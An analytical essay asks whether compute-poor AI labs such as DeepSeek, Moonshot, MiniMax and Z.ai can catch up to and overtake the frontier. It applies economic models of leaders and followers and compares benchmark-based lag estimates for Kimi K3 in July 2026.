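# Does catching up to the frontier make it easier for AI labs with little compute to overtake it later?

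## The claim and what has to be true for it to hold

AI labs are the companies and research groups that build large AI models. The frontier is the highest capability any of them has reached at a given date. Comparisons usually rely on publicly available models, because labs keep some of their strongest models private. The leading labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are at the frontier and have a lot of compute, the computing power a lab can use for experiments, training and serving users. A compute-poor lab has several times less compute than the leading labs, and in 2026 typically about ten times less. Even so, some compute-poor labs trail the frontier by only a few months.

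The staging argument is the claim that catching up to the frontier makes it easier for a lab with little compute to overtake the leaders later. Anson Ho made it in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute AI companies have and how they use it. Ho grants that some of the methods open to compute-poor labs mainly help them catch up, but writes that these methods could still matter because catching up "makes it easier to leapfrog the frontier later on". Ho's one explanation is that a lab that copies an innovation does not have to pay to discover it, and that research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. The savings make it easier for the lab to look for its own innovations or to close the compute gap. Ho does not develop the claim further.

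Catching up here means narrowing the gap to the frontier or closing it. Overtaking, or leapfrogging, means moving from behind the frontier to ahead of it on a broad measure of capability, and staying ahead for longer than one release. Topping a single coding test for three weeks does not count, and neither does having models that are only cheaper, though Ho suggests that some Chinese labs may end up competing on price instead.

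Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at the Chinese technology company Tencent, expects that three to five years might be enough for a Chinese company to take first place in AI worldwide, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*. This could happen in two ways. A lab might stay short of compute and pass the leaders with better ideas, or catching up might bring it enough money and chips that it is no longer short of compute by the time it passes them. Ho's mechanism allows for both, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

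### What compute pays for

Most of the compute that a leading lab devotes to research and development goes to experiments. Researchers test changes to the model's design, data or training method, usually on a small scale first, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. The final training run, which Epoch AI counts separately from the "derisking runs" that prepare for it, produces the model that the lab releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and other development work.

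A released model has to run on chips every time someone uses it, which is called inference. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A lab with a tenth of the chips has less compute for all of this. It can test fewer ideas at once, and it can less often run the large test that would show whether an idea holds up at scale. Its final run has to be smaller or has to wait. It may also have to turn users away. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from November 2026 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had begun to cut off long conversations and cap daily use for people who do not pay, to save computing power.

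The same spending pattern is much of why the staging argument is appealing at first. If nine-tenths of the R&D budget goes on finding out what works, a lab that learns this from someone else can avoid a large part of the spending, as Epoch AI itself infers. A follower may avoid less in practice, because a lab can know that a method works and still be unable to make it work.

### Who is short of compute, and by how much

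The clearest examples of labs with little compute are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of the Kimi models), MiniMax, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Most developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also have little compute, partly because the two groups include many of the same companies. Epoch AI also counts the French lab Mistral AI among the labs with less compute. Meta is an exception, having released open-weight models while holding compute on the scale of the leaders.

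Estimates of the gap range from about 3.5 to 1 to well over 10 to 1, mostly because they count different things. Several compare whole countries. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. *America and China*, a November 2026 Hoover Institution essay by Dan Wang, puts the ratio at roughly seven, with American labs six to nine months ahead in capability. The shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also imply a ratio of about seven, since 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

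However, a national ratio is a poor guide to the compute gap between any two labs. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs, as Epoch AI points out, and the rest is spread over several companies in each country. Ho found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and that the gap was even wider for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. In a chart of Epoch's data, Voronoi gives $0.14 billion and $0.04 billion for MiniMax, and $0.18 billion and $0.01 billion for Zhipu.

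Those figures add up to a gap of about 18 to 1. That is probably too high, because the Chinese numbers come from documents for stock-market listings in January 2026, which almost certainly don't contain full accounts for 2025. The split between the two uses is more reliable, with a gap of about 13 to 1 in R&D compute and around 50 to 1 in inference. MiniMax and Z.ai were able to put most of their compute into R&D because they had comparatively few users to serve.

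At the low end, Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American lab would do research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The ratio depends on which Chinese lab is compared. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That total would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than the 1.74 million Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI alone. A Chinese lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would have held about 9% of China's total. A lab at a 3.5-to-1 disadvantage would have needed about a quarter, unless it rented chips abroad. That share seems less plausible for a startup than for a company like Alibaba,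 which plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to the think tank Brookings.

So ten to one is a round working figure that somewhat understates the gap for MiniMax and may overstate it for the largest Chinese companies. Ho's weak guess in April 2026 was that the overall gap had not changed much so far, with some reasons to expect it to grow. Wang wrote in November that it continues to widen. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic's had reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. To stay at a tenth of that, a lab has to spend about $4 billion a year, and four times as much a year later if the trend holds.

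### Three routes and the asymmetry condition

What a compute-poor lab can hope for is to get more out of each chip. Compute efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute, and multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = compute × compute efficiency

The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before it answers. Ho cites an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for training R1, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's earlier o1. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks several months later and, if both estimates are right, used about a tenth of the training compute.

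Epoch AI's essay describes three routes to such gains. First, a lab can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than the leaders do. Second, it can copy what the leaders have invented, through published hints, gossip or hired researchers. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge from one firm's research reaches another firm that has not paid for it in full. Third, it can use the leaders' models, above all by training on text they generate, which people in the industry call distillation. Strictly, distillation means training on the stronger model's full output probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigns to every possible next piece of text. An outside customer normally sees only the text, so the looser practice is most often at issue between rival labs.

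Ho holds that a lab with little compute has a chance of overtaking only if it invents new methods. Copying a method brings a lab to roughly where the inventor was some time ago. Even a lab that understood the method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the inventor would move on in that time. Training on a rival's outputs has much the same drawback, since the rival must already have built the model.

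An efficiency gain also has to help the trailing lab more than the leader, which is the asymmetry condition. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the trailing lab has 1, and both adopt a method that triples efficiency. They now have 30 and 3 units of effective compute, so the ratio is still 10 to 1. If instead the trailing lab quadruples its efficiency with a method that is useless to the leader, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1. Ho therefore asks how much more each route helps the trailing lab than the leader.

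Invention could favour labs with more compute, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Some inventions also work better at larger scale. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, yields larger efficiency gains the more compute goes into training. However, scarcity pushes labs with little compute towards risky ideas that save it, and leaders have more to lose if a gamble fails on a far larger training run. Copying helps both sides, since leaders also read the open literature and hire researchers. Of the three, distillation seems to favour followers most, and Ho tentatively guesses that it narrows the gap by a factor of several, but less than ten.

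Ho concludes that compute-poor labs "probably can't fully make up for their 10x compute disadvantage", but calls the evidence limited and does not rule out that they could, especially if there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

This verdict does not settle whether the staging argument is right. Even if the verdict is correct, a lab three months behind could still attract the money to buy the chips it lacks. If it is wrong and several compute-poor labs draw level, they might still fail to go ahead, because they would have nobody left to copy.

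### What catching up could leave a lab with

Catching up trivially makes overtaking easier because it leaves a smaller gap to close. The staging argument is interesting only if catching up also gives the lab something it can use to go ahead. Ho names the saved research cost, but there are other candidates. Engineers who have rebuilt a frontier method may understand it well enough to improve on it. The lab also has a strong base model, meaning a broadly trained model that it can train further. A near-frontier product can earn income and draw investors, and it may help with recruitment if good researchers prefer to work close to the frontier. A strong model can also do research work, such as writing code and running experiments.

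But the leaders already have all of these things, and mostly more of them. The asymmetry condition applies to these things as much as to any algorithm. Epoch AI's essay warns that AI research tools could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed, because companies with more compute can run more copies of the best models on their own research.

Someone judging whether a particular trailing lab is in a position to overtake would therefore have to answer the following questions.

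1. What sort of competition is this? A follower that draws level might have an even chance of making the next advance, or the leader's greater resources might go on counting just as before.
2. How far behind is the lab really? The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier stood where the lab stands now. The forward-looking lag is how long the lab will need to reach today's frontier. A lab that progresses more slowly than the leaders did can be six months behind on the first measure and a year behind on the second.
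3. How did it close the gap, and did that leave it with know-how and a base model it can build on?
4. Given its compute, and the rate at which the leaders are adding to theirs, how large an efficiency advantage would it need to go ahead?
5. Can it find the next advance itself, using whatever it saved on research and whatever help its own models give?
6. Does being close to the frontier bring in chips, money, users and recruits, and does it bring them faster than the leaders get theirs?
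7. What can the leading labs do about it, for instance by keeping their best models or methods to themselves?
8. Has any lab, or any firm in a comparable industry, caught up from so far behind in resources and then gone ahead?

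## Choosing an economic model of catching up and overtaking

Economists have modeled leaders and followers since at least the 1960s, and their models differ on whether a follower has to catch up before it can overtake. The answer depends mostly on whether the next advance builds on the last one. It also depends on whether a follower that has caught up can do research as fast as the leader, and whether it can afford to keep going while it is behind. Economists developed these models for farms, manufacturers and whole countries, so some of the assumptions fit AI labs badly.

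### Spillovers and the steady gap

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain how education speeds up the spread of new technology. They pointed to American farmers, among whom the better educated tended to adopt new methods earlier. In the more realistic of their two models, the best technology known at a given time, T, improves at a constant rate. The technology in actual use, A, follows it:

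rate of increase of A = Φ × (T − A)

Φ is the speed of adoption, and it rises with education. When A is far behind T, there is a lot to adopt and A grows quickly. As A gets closer to T, its growth slows until it matches T's growth rate. From then on, the gap stays proportional to A. Better education makes the gap smaller, but the gap never closes as long as T keeps growing.

This describes a lab that only copies. A small change to the model lets the follower do research of its own as well. Let know-how mean compute efficiency, measured in natural logarithms so that growth rates add up. The leader's know-how grows at the rate g_F (F for frontier). The follower's grows at g_L (L for lagging) through its own research, plus λ times the gap through spillovers. So:

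change in the gap per year = g_F − g_L − λ × gap

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which gives:

steady gap = (g_F − g_L) / λ

Suppose that g_F is 1.1 a year, so the leader's efficiency triples every year (e^1.1 ≈ 3). This is in line with the estimate in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that new training techniques and better data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. Suppose also that the follower's own research would only double its efficiency each year (g_L = 0.7), and that λ is 2, which would halve the gap in about four months if neither lab did any research. The steady gap is then (1.1 − 0.7) / 2 = 0.2. The follower ends up about 18% less efficient than the leader (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82), or roughly two months behind it in know-how.

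The values 0.7 and 2 are illustrative, and 0.7 may be too high for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. g_L would then be about 0.35, and the follower's efficiency would settle about 31% below the leader's.

In the model, a follower that starts a year behind has a gap of 1.1, which shrinks to about 0.5 after six months and 0.3 after a year, then levels off at 0.2. The gap initially closes at a rate of 1.8 a year, so an observer who extrapolated from that rate would wrongly expect the follower to draw level after about seven months and then pull ahead.

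At parity there is nothing left to copy, so the spillovers vanish. The follower then grows at g_L alone and falls behind again unless g_L exceeds g_F. Doubling the copying rate λ to 4 halves the steady gap to 0.1, but no value of λ turns the gap into a lead. If the follower raised its own growth rate to 1.3 and went ahead, the old leader would start copying from it. With λ still at 2, the new lead would settle at 0.1, or about 10%.

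The staging argument therefore holds in this model only if catching up raises either g_L or the growth of the lab's compute. In the example, the follower's own research would have to become more than 50% faster. Compute matters because know-how is only one part of effective compute. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and 82% of its efficiency has about a twelfth of the leader's effective compute. Ho believes the staging argument because copying saves a lab research costs, but those savings help the lab overtake only if it spends them on its own research or on chips.

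The record so far looks much like a steady gap. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The best open-weight models were about four months behind in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, whose *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. These lags in capability also reflect compute, and a range of four to 14 months leaves room for other explanations. Still, the gap has lasted for years without closing, as the economic model predicts. A more recent framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu also produces a steady gap. Obstacles to adopting technology leave an economy further behind, but in the long run it grows as fast as the frontier.

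The model's weakest assumption, when applied to AI, is that λ is constant. How much a lab learns from a rival depends on what the rival reveals and on the lab's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to understand and use outside knowledge. Copying also takes time. In the simpler of Nelson and Phelps's two models, the follower uses the technology that was the best a fixed time ago. Ho roughly estimates that a new training run takes three months. With that delay, a lab that only copies stays about 24% less efficient than a leader that triples its efficiency every year, however good the copier's researchers are.

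The steady gap also grows when research speeds up, even if the lag in months stays the same. If AI tools doubled the research rate of both labs and left λ alone, the gap would double to 0.4, and the follower would be 33% less efficient instead of 18%. It would still be two months behind, because the leader would also advance twice as far in two months.

### Drawing level before going ahead

The staging argument has its closest relative in a model by Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, in which a laggard has to draw level with the leader before it can compete for the lead. Each industry has two firms, and each innovation cuts a firm's costs by a fixed factor. Research buys a chance of success. A firm that is level or ahead moves one step ahead at the average rate x per year, where x is its research effort. A firm that is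 behind draws level at the rate x + h, where h stands for imitation that costs it nothing. Effort costs βx²/2, so each extra unit is dearer than the last, and firms choose

effort = (value of the firm after a success − value now) / β

When two firms are level, competition lowers their profits, so each has a lot to gain by pulling ahead. When innovations are very large, this makes level rivals do more research than a laggard. But when innovations are very small and customers still see some difference between the two products, a firm three steps behind does about three times as much research as a level firm, because in the model a single success closes the whole gap.

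The staging argument is clearest when the winner takes everything. A laggard earns nothing, and two level firms compete so hard that they earn nothing either. Drawing level doesn't raise the laggard's profit, so it does research only for the chance to take the lead afterwards. If innovations are very large, free imitation is impossible and firms are patient, the equations imply that the laggard puts about 41% as much effort into research as a level firm does (the exact share is √2 − 1).

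But this isn't evidence that catching up has to come first, because Aghion and colleagues assume that in their model. They note that their main results would still hold if a successful laggard jumped slightly ahead of the leader instead of drawing level.

They also assume that both firms face the same research costs, which matters more for a lab that is short of compute. Under this assumption, two level firms are equally likely to make the next advance. More generally, the follower's chance is its rate of success divided by the sum of both firms' rates. If a lab with a tenth of the compute does research at just under a third of the leader's speed, as the square-root rule implies, its chance of making the next advance is about one in four. Its chance of making the next two in a row is about 6%, against 25% for an equal rival. Drawing level would still be worth something to such a lab.

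If imitation is easy (h is high), a new leader soon loses its lead, so firms that are level have less reason to try to get ahead. If imitation were instant, no firm would do any research. A lab that caught up by copying and publishes its own weights and methods should therefore expect to keep any lead only briefly.

Aghion and colleagues also tried some variations. In one, a larger gap is harder to close, so laggards do less research, while leaders and firms that are level do more because a lead is easier to defend. In another, followers learn by examining the leader's products, so a leader that is more than one step ahead may keep a finished innovation off the market.

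Some evidence supports the idea that level rivals try harder. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) compared competition and patents in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994, using data on 311 firms and weighting patents by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The effect was stronger in industries where firms were technologically close, as the theory predicts. The results don't show how often a firm that had caught up went on to lead, or how a firm with a tenth of its rival's resources would do.

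In AI, the next advance has often built on the last. Reasoning models, for example, started from strong base models, so a lab without one could not skip ahead. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In its account, a frontier lab opens each era with a new method and jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did and close the gap. This fits the catching-up half of the model well, but overtaking has yet to happen, since the labs that closed the gap did not open the next era. This is weak evidence against overtaking, because only two eras have followed a period of catching up. Even if the trailing labs had an even chance of opening each of them, they would have missed both one time in four.

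### When a small lead ends the race

A follower might also give up long before it draws level. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms competing for one patent. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the research it has already done, and one firm started slightly earlier. Either firm would expect a profit alone, but both would expect a loss if neither ever gave up.

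In that situation the follower quits at once, however small the leader's head start, and even if its own chance of winning would have been almost as good. The leader will be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even with a rival still in the race. From then on the leader will never quit, so the follower, which still expects a loss, will have to. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the follower saves its money, and closing the gap from two years to one month would not help it.

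The result depends on the follower having no way to become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues found two things that give it one.

Research may come in stages, where a firm has to make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the final one. A follower that gets lucky in the first stage then jumps ahead, and the old leader may drop out. In AI, a new method such as reasoning training could be this kind of preliminary discovery, since a lab that finds it first starts the next stage alone.

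Firms may also see each other's progress only after a delay. In this version of the model, each firm moves one step per period at low cost or two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower that is two or more steps behind gives up. A follower that is one step behind sometimes moves two steps to catch up before the leader can react, and two level firms near the end of the race both move two steps. Suppose the patent is worth 100 and moving two steps costs 12. A follower that is one step behind just before the finish can at best tie, which is worth 50, so it needs a 24% chance that the leader moves only one step to break even on moving two. The shorter the delay, the closer the follower has to be to keep competing. If the leader could watch its rival continuously, only level firms would compete.

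In this model, catching up helps a follower only if it gets close enough to the leader to stay in the race. Secrecy also helps, but labs that release open-weight models give some of it up, because leaders can see from each release how far those labs have come.

This model may not apply to AI, mainly because there is no single patent to win. Labs sell one AI model after another, and the runner-up earns money too, perhaps by charging less. MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the stock market while they were behind, rather than dropping out. Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that all firms are equally good at research and know each other's prospects, and neither is true of labs with very different amounts of compute. The model would fit better if a single lead could decide the whole race. Epoch AI's essay warns that AI research tools may give labs with more compute an advantage. If that advantage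 became strong enough, investors might conclude that a lab a few months behind would never be the favourite again, and stop funding its attempts to catch up.

### Overtaking by starting afresh

In all the models so far, being closer to the leader either helps or makes no difference. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) describes a case in which it does harm. The paper tries to explain why economic leadership passes from one country to another, as it did when Britain overtook the Netherlands. In 1700, output per person was $440 in the Netherlands and $288 in Britain, at 1970 American prices. By 1820, it was $400 in the Netherlands and $454 in Britain.

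In this model, countries get better at a technology by using it, and the experience spreads to every firm in the country. The improvement slows as the technology matures. The leading country is more productive and pays higher wages. Then a new technology appears that is better in the long run but at first less productive than the old one is for firms experienced with it. The leading country's firms have no reason to switch. Firms in the lagging country can profit from adopting the new technology because they pay lower wages.

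The leader's wages are μ/(1 − μ) times the follower's, where μ is the share of spending that goes to manufactured goods. If μ is 0.75, they are three times as high. Suppose the leader's productivity is 100 with the old technology, and the new one starts at 50. Switching would halve output per worker for the leader's firms. The follower's firms pay a third of the wages, so even at 50 their goods cost a third less to make than the leader's. They adopt the new technology, gain experience, and eventually pass the leader, which is still improving the old one.

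Now suppose the lagging country had first caught up in the old technology. Its productivity would be 100 and its wages would match the leader's. It would then turn down the new technology for the same reason as the leader, and so lose the chance to overtake.

Brezis and colleagues list four demanding conditions for overtaking. The difference in wages has to be large, and the new technology has to look unproductive to experienced users, make little use of their experience, and eventually be much more productive. They thought Japan might be overtaking the United States as they wrote. In the figures they cite, Japan's output per person rose from about a third of the American level in 1870 to almost three-quarters in 1979. Japan did not go on to overtake the United States, at least on measures that adjust for price differences.

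For AI labs, the wage condition is the hardest to meet. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. But compute matters more than wages, and American export controls make it harder for Chinese labs to buy compute. To favor the trailing labs, the new technology would have to need much less compute, or a kind that they can get more easily.

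A bigger problem is that the model is about countries. It assumes that what one firm learns also helps its neighbours, so a firm that struggles with the new technology bears the cost but shares the benefit. A leading AI lab keeps most of what it learns, at least for a while, so it has good reason to invest in a method that is worse at first. It can also try an unusual idea on a small scale without giving up its main approach. OpenAI, for example, was already a leading lab when it invented reasoning models.

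Even so, a firm that already profits from an old product gains less from a new one, because the new product partly replaces the old. Brezis and colleagues cite earlier research on this, which economists call the replacement effect. A leading lab that earns a lot from its current models might be slow to adopt a technology that made them obsolete. But AI methods have also carried over from one era to the next, which makes experience an advantage. For example, a lab that had refused to catch up in the scaling era would have had little to apply reasoning training to.

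### The imitation trap

A follower may need different skills near the frontier from those that got it there. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) models economies whose firms both adopt technology from the frontier and innovate. In the model, choosing the right managers and firms matters more for innovation than for adoption. An economy far behind the frontier therefore does well to keep its existing firms and managers and invest as much as possible. As it gets closer, it has to become more selective about both and switch to innovation.

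A simple version with invented numbers shows how a follower gets stuck. Let a be the follower's technology as a share of the frontier's, and let the frontier grow by 50% in each period. The follower's new technology is partly copied from the frontier and partly built on its own:

next a = (copying × 1 + building × a) / 1.5

A follower that specialises in imitation has a value of 0.6 for copying and 0.7 for building. One that specialises in innovation has 0.3 for copying and 1.2 for building. At 30% of the frontier, imitation is better, taking the follower to 54% in one period, compared with 44% for innovation. The two are equally good at 60%. At 70%, innovation is better, taking the follower to 76%, compared with 73% for imitation.

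A follower that keeps imitating never gets beyond 75% of the frontier, while one that switches strategy at 60% approaches 100%. The trap is easy to miss because imitation has worked best until then, and a follower at 70% gives up only three percentage points per period by continuing to imitate.

Switching from imitation to innovation too early is also a mistake. According to *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, economies that are far behind may do this, so investment subsidies or limits on competition can help them at first. But the same policies make them more likely to keep imitating for too long. In a 2002 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues added that firms that profit from such policies may bribe politicians to keep the policies in place.

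For an AI lab, imitation would mean reproducing each new method quickly and training on the outputs of stronger models. That rewards good engineering and careful use of scarce chips. Finding new methods requires researchers who can pick promising ideas and managers who will spend compute on experiments that mostly fail. A lab might keep putting off the switch from copying methods to finding them because copying the next release always seems a surer gain. State support or investors who pay for benchmark scores could have the same effect as the subsidies in the model.

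However, a lab can change course faster than a country, and a firm can switch from imitating to innovating, as Samsung did in memory chips. The trailing labs may also already be doing more than imitating. Ho notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments may only be attempts to get a rival's method to work, so the spending alone doesn't show that these labs are developing new methods. Better evidence would be leading labs starting to copy their methods.

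The model explains why some followers reach the frontier and others stop short of it. But followers in the model can't go past the frontier, so it doesn't explain how a lab that avoids the trap could then get ahead.

### Telling the models apart

More than one of these models can describe the same lab. For example, a lab might approach a steady gap because it is caught in the imitation trap, and a new technology could then change what it takes to lead. The table lists the signs that would point to each model.

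| Model | Does catching up have to come first? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gap | Yes, but it is not enough | The lag shrinks quickly and then levels off. The lab slows down when leaders reveal less. |
| Step by step | Yes, by assumption | Labs that draw level spend more on new research, and some of them make the next big advance. |
| Patent race | Only as far as needed to stay in | Labs that fall further behind stop training frontier models, or their investors withdraw. |
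| Starting afresh | No, and it can do harm | Leaders pass over a method that looks worse at first. A lab far behind adopts it and improves faster than they do. |
| Imitation trap | Yes, followed by a change of strategy | The lab has more money and chips than before but the gap stops closing. Leaders find nothing in its work to copy. |

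## Measuring how far behind a lab is

Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, the news site Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but one analyst's estimates put the model between five weeks and six months behind the American frontier. The estimates vary so much because they use different tests and different ways of counting the months.

### Looking back and looking ahead

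The backward-looking lag is the time between the release of the first frontier model that was at least as good as the trailing lab's newest model and the release of that newest model. The forward-looking lag is the time the lab still needs to reach today's frontier. Analysts have to forecast it, so most published lags are backward-looking.

The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the gap is G points on some scale, the frontier gains f points a year and the trailing lab gains s:

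backward-looking lag = G / f

forward-looking lag = G / s

If a lab is 6 points behind a frontier that gains 18 points a year, the frontier was at the lab's current level four months ago. If the lab gains 12 points a year, it will take six months to reach the frontier's current level.

Frontier scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so there is rarely a frontier model with exactly the same score as the trailing model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), handles this in two ways. It takes the frontier models that score just above and just below the trailing model and uses their release dates to bracket the lag. It also fits a smooth line to each side's best models and measures the distance between the lines. A fitted line depends less on a single lucky release, but it also hides real changes of pace.

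### From test scores to one number

A single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) is a poor measure of how far behind a lab is, because the best models soon get almost everything right and their scores become too close to distinguish them. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into a composite index.

The simplest kind is a weighted average, such as the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company chooses the tests and how much each one counts. In the version it introduced a month before K3 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), office work counted for 20%, command-line tasks for 16%, banking tasks for 14% and scientific programming for 8%. Tests of knowledge, reasoning and long documents made up the remaining 42%.

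Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, grouped into four categories that each make up a quarter of the total. Some results have to be converted before they are added to the total. For example, a test of long office projects gives each model a rating like a chess player's. A rating of 1,500 converts to 50%, which adds 7.5 points to the model's total because the test has a weight of 15%.

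For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI doesn't set the weights by hand. It infers from the results how hard each test is and how able each model is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100% and reaches 50% when C equals D. This resembles item response theory, a method for comparing people who have answered different exam questions.

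Two models with capabilities of 150 and 155 would score 88% and 95% on an easy test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. On a hard test with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope, they would score 27% and 50%. The better model's lead would enter a weighted average as 7 points on the easy test and 23 on the hard one, but in Epoch AI's method both leads correspond to the same 5-point difference in capability.

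Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences between models are meaningful, because adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

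The method treats capability as a single number, though Ho and colleagues concede that it isn't one. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Someone also has to choose which tests to include. A model's score can change without anyone retesting it, because Epoch AI refits all the values when new results arrive.

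Artificial Analysis has since added a Progress Index, which applies item response theory to the company's tests. The company says this allows comparisons between models released years apart. The Progress Index resembles ECI in method and the Intelligence Index in what it tests.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

About a week before Kimi K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3* (2026).

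The results that made K3 look like a refutation at first came mostly from tests of vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. These made up 24 of the 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot published results, and scaling01 found no cybersecurity tests, no tests with very long documents and no serious mathematics on the list. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

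K3 also did well in independent testing. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 57 on the Intelligence Index, third behind Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. K3's score falls between those of Opus 4.8, which scored 56 and was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. This estimate is sensitive to small differences in score. If K3 had scored 55, it would only have matched GPT-5.5, and its lag would have been 2.8 months.

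Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 computed a preliminary one from the results available and got 155.5. That puts K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March, which makes the lag 4.4 to 5.3 months. This range is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in K3's score, which had a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Based on Epoch AI's published scores for American models, a model at the bottom of that interval would have been about seven months behind, and one at the top just under three.

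The two indices differ mainly because they use different tests. K3 was strong at agentic work and short programming tasks, which made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. ECI also includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the Intelligence Index had nothing comparable. According to The Decoder, K3 solved about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%.

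scaling01's working gives an idea of how much this mattered. Before any of Epoch AI's results came in, scaling01 had predicted K3's ECI from its Intelligence Index score, using the usual relationship between the two, and got 158.3. The later figure was 2.8 points lower, which is more than two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

scaling01's forward-looking lag adds a third number. Anthropic had given a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, a limited release on 7 April, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. On Moonshot's own trend of 13.8 points a year, the lab would reach that level around 23 December, or 8.6 months after Mythos Preview came out. This count starts on 7 April, when K3 did not yet exist. From K3's launch, the remaining wait was about 5.3 months.

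| Method | K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking on ECI, from Mythos Preview's release | 8.6 |
| Forward-looking on ECI, from K3's launch | 5.3 |

The preliminary ECI figures are a better guide than the Intelligence Index to whether K3 had caught up in general, because they cover a wider range of abilities. The Intelligence Index may be more relevant to a company that only wants help with office work and programming, but K3 may have been further behind in programming than that index suggests. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and so has a stake in the matter, told The Decoder that K3 was about as good in agentic coding as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That would put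 it three and a half to six and a half months behind.

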